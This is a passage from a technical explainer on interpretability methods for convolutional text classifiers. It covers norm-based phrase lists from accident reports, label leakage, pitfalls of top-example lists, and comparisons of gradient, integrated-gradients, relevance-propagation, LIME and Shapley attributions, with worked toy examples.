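Here $x_m$ is the projected vector of word *m*, $A_m$ and *U* are the weights of the two layers, and *a* and *d* are their biases. The result has one signed number per class. "Poverty" now gets a small negative score for Trump. Trump often used "many", but it also gets a small negative score in this passage because it follows "too", and "too many" is more typical of Barack Obama.

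The word scores still don't add up to the class score. The network applies ReLU once to the combined input from all words, while the weighted saliency applies it to each word separately and adds both biases every time. A word that matters only in combination with a distant word can therefore score little more than the biases. The method also requires a network with the projection built in, so it doesn't work on an ordinary convolutional classifier that has already been trained.

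## Collecting predictive phrases over a whole dataset

Finding the phrases a network generally associates with a category requires combining results from many documents. Baker and colleagues did this with construction accident reports, ranking the regions of each report by norm. They were looking for precursors, their term for conditions or behaviors that someone could notice before an accident, such as a blocked walkway.

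### Precursors in 90,000 accident reports

A company in the oil and gas sector provided more than 90,000 reports of incidents on five continents, from the early 2000s to 2018. Hundreds of people wrote them, and about a quarter are machine translations into English. Each report has up to four text fields: a title, a description, details of the surroundings and the root cause. Baker and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four outcomes: incident type, injury type, injured body part and severity.

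The networks took up to 200 words as input and had branches with windows of two, three and four words. Each branch had 100 filters, or 300 in the network for incident type, which had by far the most training data (82,474 reports). The word vectors came from the company's own reports because such reports use very specialized vocabulary.

The table compares the convolutional networks with a support vector machine and an attention network, which reads words in sequence and learns how much weight to give each word and sentence. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over the categories of each outcome. F1 combines the share of a category's reports that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that category that are correct.

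| Outcome | Convolutional network | Attention network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident type (6 categories) | 63.3 | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| Injury type (4) | 78.2 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Body part (6) | 84.4 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Severity (2) | training failed | 80.1 | 82.9 |

Random guessing would score about 16 on incident type, so the convolutional network learned a great deal. It was still the weakest of the three classifiers on every outcome. Baker and colleagues used the test data to decide when to stop training the neural networks, which may have made the networks' scores slightly too high.

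To collect phrases, they passed every training report through the trained network, recorded the regions with the highest norms and combined them by category. They don't state how many regions they recorded per report, or whether they grouped the reports by actual or predicted category. The table shows some of the ten highest-scoring phrases for three categories.

| Category | Phrases and scores |
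|---|---|
| Access (incident type) | "access to" (110,964), "trip hazard" (78,240), "blocked by" (38,836), "obstructed by" (28,291) |
| Rules (incident type) | "not wearing" (36,603), "speeding in car park" (22,815), "smoking in" (21,660), "dropped object" (17,788) |
| Eye (body part) | "body in the eye" (1,258,490), "the eye" (1,175,559), "in the eye" (852,800), "his eye" (477,763) |

"Trip hazard", "blocked by" and "speeding in car park" describe things someone could notice before an accident, while the phrases for the eye category mostly describe the injury itself.

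Baker and colleagues also made lists with gradient saliency, which scores a word by how fast the class score changes as the word's vector changes. They recorded the most salient words in each report and joined neighboring words whose saliency was much higher than the rest. For the access category, the phrases include "trip hazards on main" (2,670), "slippery floor deck 3" (2,210) and "slipping hazard on stairs an" (2,061). For injuries from foreign bodies, the phrases include "something enter into eye" (61,122) and "went on his eye while grinding a", where "grinding" is a possible precursor.

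They found the two methods mostly complementary and recommend using both. For access, "blocked by" and "obstructed by" appear only in the norm list, and "slippery floor" and "slipping hazard" only in the gradient list. (They also attribute "slippery floor" to the norm list in their text, but it isn't there.) Some of this difference may come from how each method divides the text. The norm method uses fixed windows, so every "trip hazard" adds to the same entry. The gradient method joins runs of varying length, and three of its ten entries for access are versions of the same phrase: "trip hazards on main", "a potential trip fall hazard deck" and "a trip hazard on an". Combining them would have left room for other phrases, perhaps some from the norm list.

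### What the scores could mean

Baker and colleagues don't define the scores in the norm lists, but the scores can't be plain counts. A 200-word text has 197 four-word regions, so the 2,121 eye reports in the training set have about 418,000 regions in total. The score of "body in the eye" is three times that number.

The scores are plausibly sums of norms over all the recorded occurrences of a phrase. Baker and colleagues describe adding up scores this way for the attention network. But a simple sum doesn't seem to fully explain the numbers. If "body in the eye" occurred once in every eye report, its average norm would have to be 593. With 100 filters, that would require activations of around 59 each, which is very high.

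The list for the attention network has a clearer discrepancy. That network divides a total weight of 1 among the words of each report. Over the 18,432 training reports on slips, trips and falls, no word's weights could add up to more than 18,432, but the published score for "water" is 1,816,970. Baker and colleagues must have scaled these scores in some way they don't describe, and may have done the same with the norms.

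The order of phrases within a list is therefore easier to interpret than the scores. Comparing scores across outcomes isn't safe, because each outcome has its own network and norms depend on the scale of the filters. For example, the top score for the access category is less than a tenth of the top score for eye, even though the network for incident type had three times as many filters as the one for body part, and access had over four times as many training reports as eye.

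Even a single list ranks phrases from different branches, whose norms aren't comparable. "In the eye" must be at least as frequent as "body in the eye", which contains it, but the longer phrase has the higher score. This may be because four-word filters add up more word scores and produce larger activations.

### Sums, averages, counts and contrasts

Suppose the small network classifies five reviews. It gives these three a positive score:

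- "dull plot but truly superb acting" (+1)
- "the acting was truly superb" (+3)
- "truly superb as was the acting" (+3)

It scores both "the acting was dull" and "dull despite the acting" −2. We can record the two regions with the highest norms in each review, then combine the records for the positive class in several ways. The contrast in the table is the share of positive reviews with a record of the phrase minus the share of negative reviews with one. The last column sums the phrase's exact contributions to the scores of all three positive reviews.

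| Phrase | Sum of norms | Average norm | Positive reviews | Contrast | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acting | **8** | 4 | **2 of 3** | −33 points | 0 |
| truly superb | 6 | 3 | **2 of 3** | **+67 points** | **+9** |
| superb acting | 4.47 | **4.47** | 1 of 3 | +33 points | 0 |
| dull plot | 3.61 | 3.61 | 1 of 3 | +33 points | −2 |

The sum ranks "the acting" first because the phrase is common and excites filter 3, although it has no effect on any score. The average ranks "superb acting" first, although it occurs only once. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes the same dilemma for word scores in general. Adding up noisy scores favors frequent words such as "the", and averaging them favors rare words that matter in only a few documents.

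Frequency probably has a large effect on Baker and colleagues' lists. Accident reports about eyes will often contain "in the eye", so a list of the most frequent phrases might look similar. Baker and colleagues don't make this comparison. They also say the method is most useful for finding less frequent and less obvious precursors, but summing ranks those phrases lower.

Overlapping windows and repeated text inflate the sums further. Each occurrence of "body in the eye" can add to three entries in the list, because it also contains "in the eye" and "the eye". Many reports seem to state the injury twice, probably once in the title and once in the description. One entry in the gradient list for foreign bodies contains "foreign body into the eye" twice in a row. Counting each phrase at most once per document and keeping only the highest-ranked of several overlapping regions fix these problems.

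A document count still favors common phrases, as "the acting" shows. The contrast corrects for this by subtracting how often the phrase occurs in other classes. With more than two classes, one can use the rule that *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies when comparing several sets of texts. For a phrase, this means taking the share of documents in the target class that contain it and subtracting the highest share in any other class. A phrase that is common in two accident categories would then score low in both.

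Mor and colleagues correct for word frequency within a single class. Their method starts from anchors. An occurrence of a word is an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when the word remains and a language model replaces other words at random. One established way to combine anchors scores each word by the square root of the number of times it is an anchor, which gives the same order within a class as the plain count. Another divides the count by the word's total occurrences, so a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score.

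Their alternative compares two shares. If $a_w$ is word *w*'s share of all anchor occurrences in a class and $n_w$ is its share of all other occurrences, the score is

$$q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a_w - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) n_w$$

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine rather than noise. Suppose α is 0.5, and "the" makes up 3% of the anchors and 5% of the other occurrences. Its score is 6% − 5% = 1%. A word with 2% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other occurrences scores 3.9%, although it is an anchor less often. One could apply the same formula to norms by treating a phrase as an anchor whenever it is among the top regions of its document.

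Mor and colleagues also use a test that could apply to any such list. They delete the top word from every document in the class, then the top two, and so on up to *k*, and average the drop in the class's probability. Deleting several phrases together is useful with max-pooling, because removing "in the eye" alone may have little effect if "into eye" takes its place. In one experiment, their method found a list within seconds that scored better on this test than those found by summing or averaging in ten minutes.

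Another test is to train new networks on the listed words alone, as Marzban and Crick did. In the 2021 version of their paper, training on only the top 1% of the vocabulary (234 words) gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the full vocabulary.

### Association with a category and support for it

A contrast between classes still doesn't show how a phrase affects the score. In the small example, "dull plot" has a contrast of +33 points for the positive class because the only review that contains it is positive. The phrase lowered that review's score by 2, but "truly superb" raised it by more.

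The same can happen in any list that ranks phrases by norm within each category, since a phrase gets its category only from the documents it appears in. A phrase can reach the top because it supports that category, supports a different one, or activates filters that barely affect the output.

Some phrases in Baker and colleagues' list for the rules category may well occur in reports of broken rules but could have raised the scores of other categories more. "Dropped object" is in the top ten, but dropped objects are a separate category of incident. "Not wearing" and "without wearing" are also in the list, but personal protective equipment has its own category. "Risk" is in the lists for both access and rules, so it may do little to distinguish them.

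Adding up each phrase's contributions to the class scores, as in the last column of the small table, would settle this. Baker and colleagues could have done this calculation, since their networks had only a softmax layer after pooling.

The list for the support vector machine uses signed weights. A positive weight means the word counts toward the category, so "smoking" (3.82) and "speeding" (2.25) support the rules category in that classifier. The sum of norms for "smoking in" shows only that the convolutional network responded to the phrase in reports about rules.

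### Reports that name the outcome

Many accident reports state the outcome that the classifier has to predict, which is a form of label leakage. For example, the phrase "foreign body in the eye" names the body part. Such phrases probably contribute a lot to the network's F1 score of 96.5 for the eye category.

If the network relies on leaked phrases such as "in the eye", a faithful phrase list should include them. But they make the list less useful for preventing accidents, because nobody can observe "in the eye" beforehand. The support vector machine's lists had more leakage. Almost all of their top ten entries were about outcomes, and Baker and colleagues picked the precursors they present by hand from the top 50. They suggest that the support vector machine was better at finding the parts of the text that contained the answer, which could partly explain its higher accuracy.

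They propose three remedies:

- **Use fewer text fields.** Titles seem to reveal the outcome most often, so one could leave them out. The other fields reveal it too, though less often on average.
- **Remove the phrases the network relied on and train it again.** This keeps more of the text, but it could also remove genuine precursors. One would have to check whether the share of precursors in the list improves.
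- **Cut the text at telltale words.** Everything after words such as "hospital" or "taken to" probably describes what followed the accident. One could also delete only the sentences that contain these words.

Baker and colleagues didn't test any of these. They expect each one to lower accuracy, but the results would be closer to a real forecast, which can use only what people knew before the accident. Removing phrases and retraining may take several rounds, because a network that can no longer use "in the eye" could start relying on other words for the same injury.

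Even a list of genuine precursors wouldn't show whether a condition makes an accident more likely. All the texts are incident reports, so the network learns which conditions distinguish one kind of incident from another, without data from similar workplaces where nothing happened.

### How far to trust lists of top examples

Baker and colleagues' lists are one of several methods that explain part of a network by showing the inputs that activate it most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied this approach to a convolutional network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. To find which part of an image activated a unit (the image equivalent of a filter), they made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small patch covered in a different place, and measured how much the unit's activation changed. A text network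 with one convolution layer doesn't need this step, because each activation comes from a known window.

Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that activated each unit most strongly. The workers named a common theme and marked the segments that didn't fit it. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the segments. Early layers responded mainly to colors and simple shapes, and later ones more often to objects such as lamps, although the network was trained only on scene labels. These results show that many units have consistent top examples, but give less information about images that activate a unit moderately, or about how later layers use its output.

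In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used similar lists to repair convolutional text classifiers. For each filter, they collected the phrases that max-pooling selected in the training documents and drew them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher activations. Crowd workers judged which class each cloud was relevant to. If their answer did not match the filter's output weights, the researchers could switch the filter off and retrain the final layer.

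They first checked whether people could judge filters from these clouds. They trained networks with 30 filters on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some filters would be poor, and ranked the filters by the workers' ratings. Switching off the ten best-rated filters lowered performance considerably, while switching off the ten worst-rated raised it slightly. On a product classification task, removing the worst-rated filters lowered performance slightly, so even those were of some use. One filter for restaurant reviews had a cloud that some workers considered positive, but its output weights favored the negative class (0.385 against 0.209), so the phrases alone would have given the wrong impression of what it did.

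The clouds also helped find patterns that wouldn't carry over to other data. In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 filters based on the workers' answers. The F1 score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious web pages from another source.

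Results on gender bias were mixed. For a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from nurses by their biographies, switching off filters reduced the difference in error rates between men and women. For classifiers of abusive language, following the workers' answers increased the bias. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because they were relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every filter whose cloud involved gendered words, which lowered most bias measures but also accuracy. A filter that detects several things at once is hard to repair by switching it off, even if its list of phrases is accurate.

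Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more basic problem with top examples. BERT is a transformer that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers looked for the sentences that gave the highest values for one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, several described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

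They repeated this with 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 numbers, and had two annotators look for a pattern in each list of ten sentences.

| Sentences shown | Lists in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
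| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

A clear theme in a list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme. One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A few unusual sentences also dominated the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, but leaving them out didn't remove the illusion.

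A filter in a one-layer text classifier is easier to interpret than a neuron in BERT, because its value depends only on a few words and training adapts it to one task. But its top phrases still depend on the documents run through the network. A filter that responds to "my 3 year old" may look like a detector of satisfied parents in clothing reviews and like something else in medical records. Phrase lists from random combinations of filters, or from an untrained network, would also be a useful control. If they looked as sensible as the filter's list, the theme of that list would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

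Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its top examples from a large collection of varied sources and presents examples from at least two of them for each neuron. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron's top examples could still all come from one kind of text.

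### The same operation on features of language models

Some recent classifiers apply max-pooling to the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's activations. They keep each feature's highest activation in the text and pass these values to a linear layer. As with a convolutional network, one can trace each maximum back to the word where it occurred. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also sets pooled values above 1 to 1 and all others to 0. According to the paper, the best way to pool such features is still unclear.

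*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes training such a classifier to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons and looking up the training examples that activated its most heavily weighted features. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words and italic headings. In three of the artificial datasets, it was active in 10–15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with harm. The feature's weight in the linear layer showed which class it supported, and the examples showed what it responded to.

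The max-pooled classifier did better on artificial prompts than a version that used only the features active at the last word, but worse on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues point out that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, so it may fit accidental patterns more easily.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the method to detect AI-written text. They max-pooled features from four layers of a language model and joined the results, much as a convolutional classifier joins its branches. For one set of academic peer reviews, they report how many documents activate a feature and how much the classifier's score changes on average when they set the feature to zero. A positive change in the table means the feature counts toward AI authorship.

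| What the feature responds to | Human reviews | AI reviews | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more details | 1,400 | 79,922 | +1.002 |
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 | +0.672 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 | +0.515 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 | −0.919 |
| A closing parenthesis and a period | 45,779 | 30 | −0.745 |

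Each feature's counts and effect indicate the same class, but the counts don't reliably indicate the size of the effect. A closing parenthesis followed by a period is about 1,500 times as common in the human reviews, while "I" at the start of a sentence is less than eight times as common but has the larger effect. The difference between a feature's counts in the two classes ranks these two features correctly, but it ranks the word "potential" above double colons after bold headings, even though the double colons have the larger effect.

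These lists can also expose leakage. On a broader collection of texts, the top feature of one classifier responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which nearly reveal the correct label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that helps with this kind of inspection. It shows a feature's example texts alongside how often the classifier was right on texts that activate the feature and how the predicted probabilities change with the size of the activation.

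Finding the peak word is less conclusive in a language model than in a convolutional network. A language model's activation at one word can depend on everything before it, so the snippet around the peak may leave out the words that caused the peak.

Dugan and colleagues reduce the risk of misreading a feature by drawing examples from its whole range of activations rather than only the highest. A language model writes a description from these examples, then uses it to predict how strongly other documents activate the feature. The researchers keep only features for which these predictions are accurate enough. A description can still be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description "the word Tom" would predict the feature's activations perfectly. In an informal check, the researchers found that about half of the descriptions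 they examined were too broad to some degree.

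## What gradient and perturbation saliency compute on the same network

Gradient saliency and perturbation saliency are the main alternatives to reading phrases from the activations before pooling. Gradient saliency, which Baker and colleagues also used, rates a word by how fast the class score changes with the word's vector. Perturbation saliency rates a word by how the class score changes when the word is removed or replaced. Both also work on networks whose activations no longer correspond to phrases. In a one-layer convolutional classifier, max-pooling strongly affects the results of both.

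### Following the gradient back to the words

In a linear classifier, each input feature has one weight, and the size of the weight shows how strongly the feature affects the score. Deeper networks have no such weights, but close to any particular input the score is almost linear, with its derivatives as the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013) used the absolute values of these derivatives to find the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, 2015) applied the idea to word vectors.

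A word's vector has *d* numbers, so the word has *d* derivatives, which together form its gradient. The norm of this gradient is the word's score. As Tixier puts it, the highest-scoring words are those that need to change the least to change the class score the most.

Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, works from the score back to the words:

1. The derivative of the score with respect to filter *j*'s pooled value is its output weight $W_j$.
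2. The pooled value came from a single region, so the winning region gets the whole derivative and every other region gets zero.
3. ReLU leaves the derivative unchanged if the activation is positive, and otherwise sets it to zero.
4. Each word in the winning region gets the derivative multiplied by the filter's weights for that word's slot.

If $N_j$ is filter *j*'s winning region and word *m* is in slot *k* of it, the word's gradient is

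$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_m} = \sum_{j\,:\,m \in N_j} W_j\, f_{jk}$$

where the sum leaves out filters whose pooled value is zero. A region that wins nothing adds nothing to this sum, however high its norm. In the small network, "superb acting" wins only the unused filter 3, so "acting" has a gradient of zero and "superb" gets its gradient only through "truly superb".

Gradients also avoid the norm's scaling problem. Doubling a filter's weights and halving its output weight leaves the product $W_j f_{jk}$ unchanged, so the three rescaled networks that ranked phrases differently by norm have identical gradients. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations, a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls implementation invariance.

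But the formula contains the weights of the word's slot, not the word itself. The table shows the effect in the small network. It assumes one-hot word vectors because the word scores alone don't determine the gradients.

| Word | Norm of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | −2 |
| plot | 2 | 0 |
| but | 0 | 0 |
| truly | 2.24 | +1 |
| superb | 2.24 | +2 |
| acting | 0 | 0 |
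| **Sum** | | **+1** |

"Plot" gets the same gradient norm as "dull", although filter 1 gives it a score of 0, because both words are in filter 1's winning region and the filter has the same weights in both slots. The gradient correctly shows that the score is sensitive to the word in that position. If a second "dull" replaced "plot", filter 1's value would rise to 4 and the score would fall to −1. But the gradient norm doesn't show that "plot" itself added nothing to the score. This could be why phrases in Baker and colleagues' gradient lists sometimes end in neutral words, as in "a trip hazard on an".

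In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference with two investments. One returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other returns 10. The gradient is larger for the second, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final $115,000. An explanation of a prediction usually needs to show how much each input contributed to the result, as this second calculation does.

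The gradient norm also has no sign, so it gives "dull" a score similar to that of "plot" rather than one opposite to that of "superb". A gradient can also miss words that mattered. Li and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Only the second clause had high saliency, but the network must have used the first clause too, because it rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive.

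Differentiating a class's probability instead of its score matters when one combines gradients from many documents. For two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the score *z* multiplied by σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). This factor is 0.20 for a score of 1 and 0.05 for a score of 3. It doesn't change the ranking within a document, but it gives confident predictions less weight in a ranking across the whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score before softmax, partly because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

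### Gradient times input and related methods

Gradient times input multiplies each number in a word's gradient by the matching number in its vector and adds up the products:

$$x_m \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_m} = \sum_{j\,:\,m \in N_j} W_j\,(f_{jk} \cdot x_m)$$

The part in parentheses is the score the filter gives the word in its slot. So the results for the small network match those of Cheng and colleagues' convolution attribution and add up to the score of +1.

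Biases can break this match. Suppose filter 2 has a bias of −1, added before ReLU. Its pooled value falls from 3 to 2 and the score from +1 to 0, but gradient times input still adds up to +1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, corrects this. It starts from a baseline input that carries no information, usually a vector of zeros for every word, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. With an all-zero baseline, word *m* gets

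$$\text{IG}_m = x_m \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z(\alpha x)}{\partial x_m}\, d\alpha$$

where α is the fraction of the path covered and $\partial z(\alpha x)/\partial x_m$ is the gradient at that point. The results always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In the example, filter 2's value along the path is ReLU(3α − 1), which stays at zero for the first third. "Truly" and "superb" therefore get two-thirds of their previous values.

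The usual form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's score among its inputs, also accounts for biases. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to a convolutional text classifier. At the pooling layer, a "winner-take-all" rule gives a filter's whole share to its winning region. The method divides each bias evenly among the inputs, so "truly" and "superb" each lose 0.5.

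| Word | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| truly | +1 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| superb | +2 | +1.33 | +1.5 |
| **Sum (the score is 0)** | **+1** | **0** | **0** |

Without biases, all three columns would be identical. Ancona and colleagues also prove that in any network with only ReLU nonlinearities, gradient times input equals a version of relevance propagation that assigns the biases their own share of the relevance. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

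Dividing biases evenly can also give credit to irrelevant words. If the small network's final layer had a bias of 0.3, Arras and colleagues' rule would assign 0.1 to each filter. Filter 3's share would go to "acting", which has no effect on the score.

Integrated gradients is more useful when the network has a hidden layer after pooling. In the earlier example, a hidden unit added the pooled values 2 and 3, subtracted 4 and produced 1, and gradient times value gave the two filters scores of 2 and 3. The unit is active only for the last fifth of the path from zero to the pooled values, so integrated gradients gives the filters scores of 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to the unit's output of 1.

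Integrated gradients doesn't help with regions that lose at max pooling, however. With an all-zero baseline, each point on the path scales every word vector by the same factor. In a network with one convolution layer, this scales all of a filter's raw values by that factor too, so the same region wins at every point, and integrated gradients uses the same winning regions as the plain gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network of Kim's type that classified questions by the kind of answer they need. "How many" and "total number" counted toward a numeric answer, as expected. The name "charles" counted toward a yes/no answer, which showed that the network had picked up an accidental pattern.

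"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that averaging gradients at 20 to 300 points usually brings the sum of the scores within 5% of the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, and it recommends checking this sum. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, uses 500 points for a sentiment classifier with max-pooling. It then divides the word scores by their overall norm for display, so the displayed scores no longer add up to that difference.

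### Removing words and fitting simple models

Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version for images, which covers part of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. For text, one can delete a word, which makes its neighbors adjacent, or replace its vector with zeros.

In the small network, blanking has these effects:

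- Without "superb", filter 2's highest value is 1, from "truly". The score falls by 2.
- Without "truly", "superb" still gives filter 2 a value of 2. The score falls by 1.
- Without "truly superb", filter 2 has nothing left to detect. The score falls by 3.
- Without "dull", filter 1 has nothing left to detect. The score rises by 2.

Blanking any other single word changes nothing. The results match gradient times input because in this review the words' effects add up, whichever words one blanks together. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including these two and integrated gradients, give the same results when a network behaves linearly in this way.

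Blanking "truly superb" lowers the score more than removing its row from the table of activations would, because blanking also removes "superb" from the phrase "superb acting".

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used deletion to find mistakes in recurrent sentiment networks. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label and looked for words whose removal improved the prediction. One such word was "revelatory" in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". They also trained a separate model to find the fewest words whose removal changes the predicted class. In the small network, removing "superb" alone would be enough.

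LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For text, it works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the text with different words missing. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze give the example "I hate this movie", which might become "I this movie" or "hate movie".
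2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original.
4. It reports the linear model's coefficients as the word scores.

On the small network's review, a linear model fits the score perfectly, so LIME without a penalty on the coefficients gives +1, +2 and −2 again. In general, the results depend on which copies LIME draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty.

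Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a profit among players who earned it together. For text, the players are words or phrases. One adds them to an empty document in some order, records how much each changes the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score with only the words in *S* present and there are *n* words, word *i* gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

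Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only way to give each word one score that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing words get zero, and a word's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every combination of words. They also show that LIME's usual weighting of the perturbed copies of the text produces scores that don't meet these conditions, and derive a weighting that produces scores that do.

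The proof does not specify what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee average the output over plausible replacements, while the examples here use zeros. Different choices can give different values for the same network.

### Repeated phrases, runners-up and other interactions

The methods agree on the small review because no phrase in it could replace another. In "dull plot but truly superb truly superb acting", blanking either copy of "truly superb" leaves the score unchanged, because the other copy still gives filter 2 a value of 3. Blanking both copies lowers the score by 3, so blanking one at a time misses the effect of the praise.

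The second review is "truly superb acting and a superb score". The classifier's score is 3, all from "truly superb". Blanking that phrase lowers the score by only 1, because pooling then selects the later "superb", which has a value of 2. The table below shows the results of several methods for both reviews. For norms, it uses the highest-ranked region that contains the later "superb".

| Method | First and second "truly superb" | "Truly superb" and later "superb" |
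|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Blanking each separately | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 1 |

Gradient times input gives all the credit to one copy of a repeated phrase, and which copy depends on how the program breaks ties. The norm identifies both copies, so it works better here than the gradient or single deletions, but it can also flag repeated phrases that had no effect.

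Shapley values split the credit because each copy comes first in half of the orders. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with three men who score 5, 4 and 0 and win money according to the highest score. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, whereas a winner-take-all rule gives 5, 0 and 0. The split isn't more faithful just because most people may find it fairer, since the network used only the winner's value in this case, even though the runner-up could have won in other circumstances. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two approaches also disagree on the minimum of two numbers, and consider the choice between the results somewhat subjective.

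The score LIME gives the repeated phrase depends on how many words the perturbed copies keep. Suppose LIME removes each "truly superb" as a unit and keeps each one with probability *q*. If the copies have equal weights, each phrase gets a coefficient of 3(1 − *q*), because it affects the output only when the other is missing. The coefficient is 1.5 when *q* is 0.5, but only 0.3 when *q* is 0.9. A common version of LIME avoids this problem by removing every occurrence of a word together. "Truly" and "superb" then get +1 and +2 again, but the scores no longer refer to positions in the text.

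Shapley values for regions can be calculated directly from the table of activations, without running the network again. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) lists linearity among the defining properties of Shapley values, so we can calculate them for each filter separately, multiply by the filter's output weight and add up the results. In the original small review, filter 2 has activations of 1 for "but truly", 2 for "superb acting" and 3 for "truly superb". All three regions share the first unit equally, "superb acting" and "truly superb" share the second, and "truly superb" gets the third. Their values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, and with −2 for "dull plot" the total is +1. However, this method assumes that regions can be removed independently, although "truly superb" and "superb acting" share a word.

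Deletion can also find words that kept a phrase from winning, which lists of winning phrases miss. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, "not" lowers a filter's value for "is not good" from 5.1 to 1.7. If another phrase in the review scores 4, "is not good" loses, and "not" gets a gradient of zero. Blanking "not" lets the phrase win and raises the filter's pooled value from 4 to 5.1.

The hidden unit discussed above shows that one score per input cannot describe every interaction. The unit outputs 1 only if both pooled values are present, so deleting either one lowers the output by 1, and the two deletion scores add up to 2. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, unless a model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs by adding up individual scores.

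### Inputs the network never saw in training

Removing words often produces text that nobody would write, such as "dull plot but acting". Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may then drop only because the network was not trained on anything similar. LIME and Shapley values rely on many such texts, some with most of the words missing.

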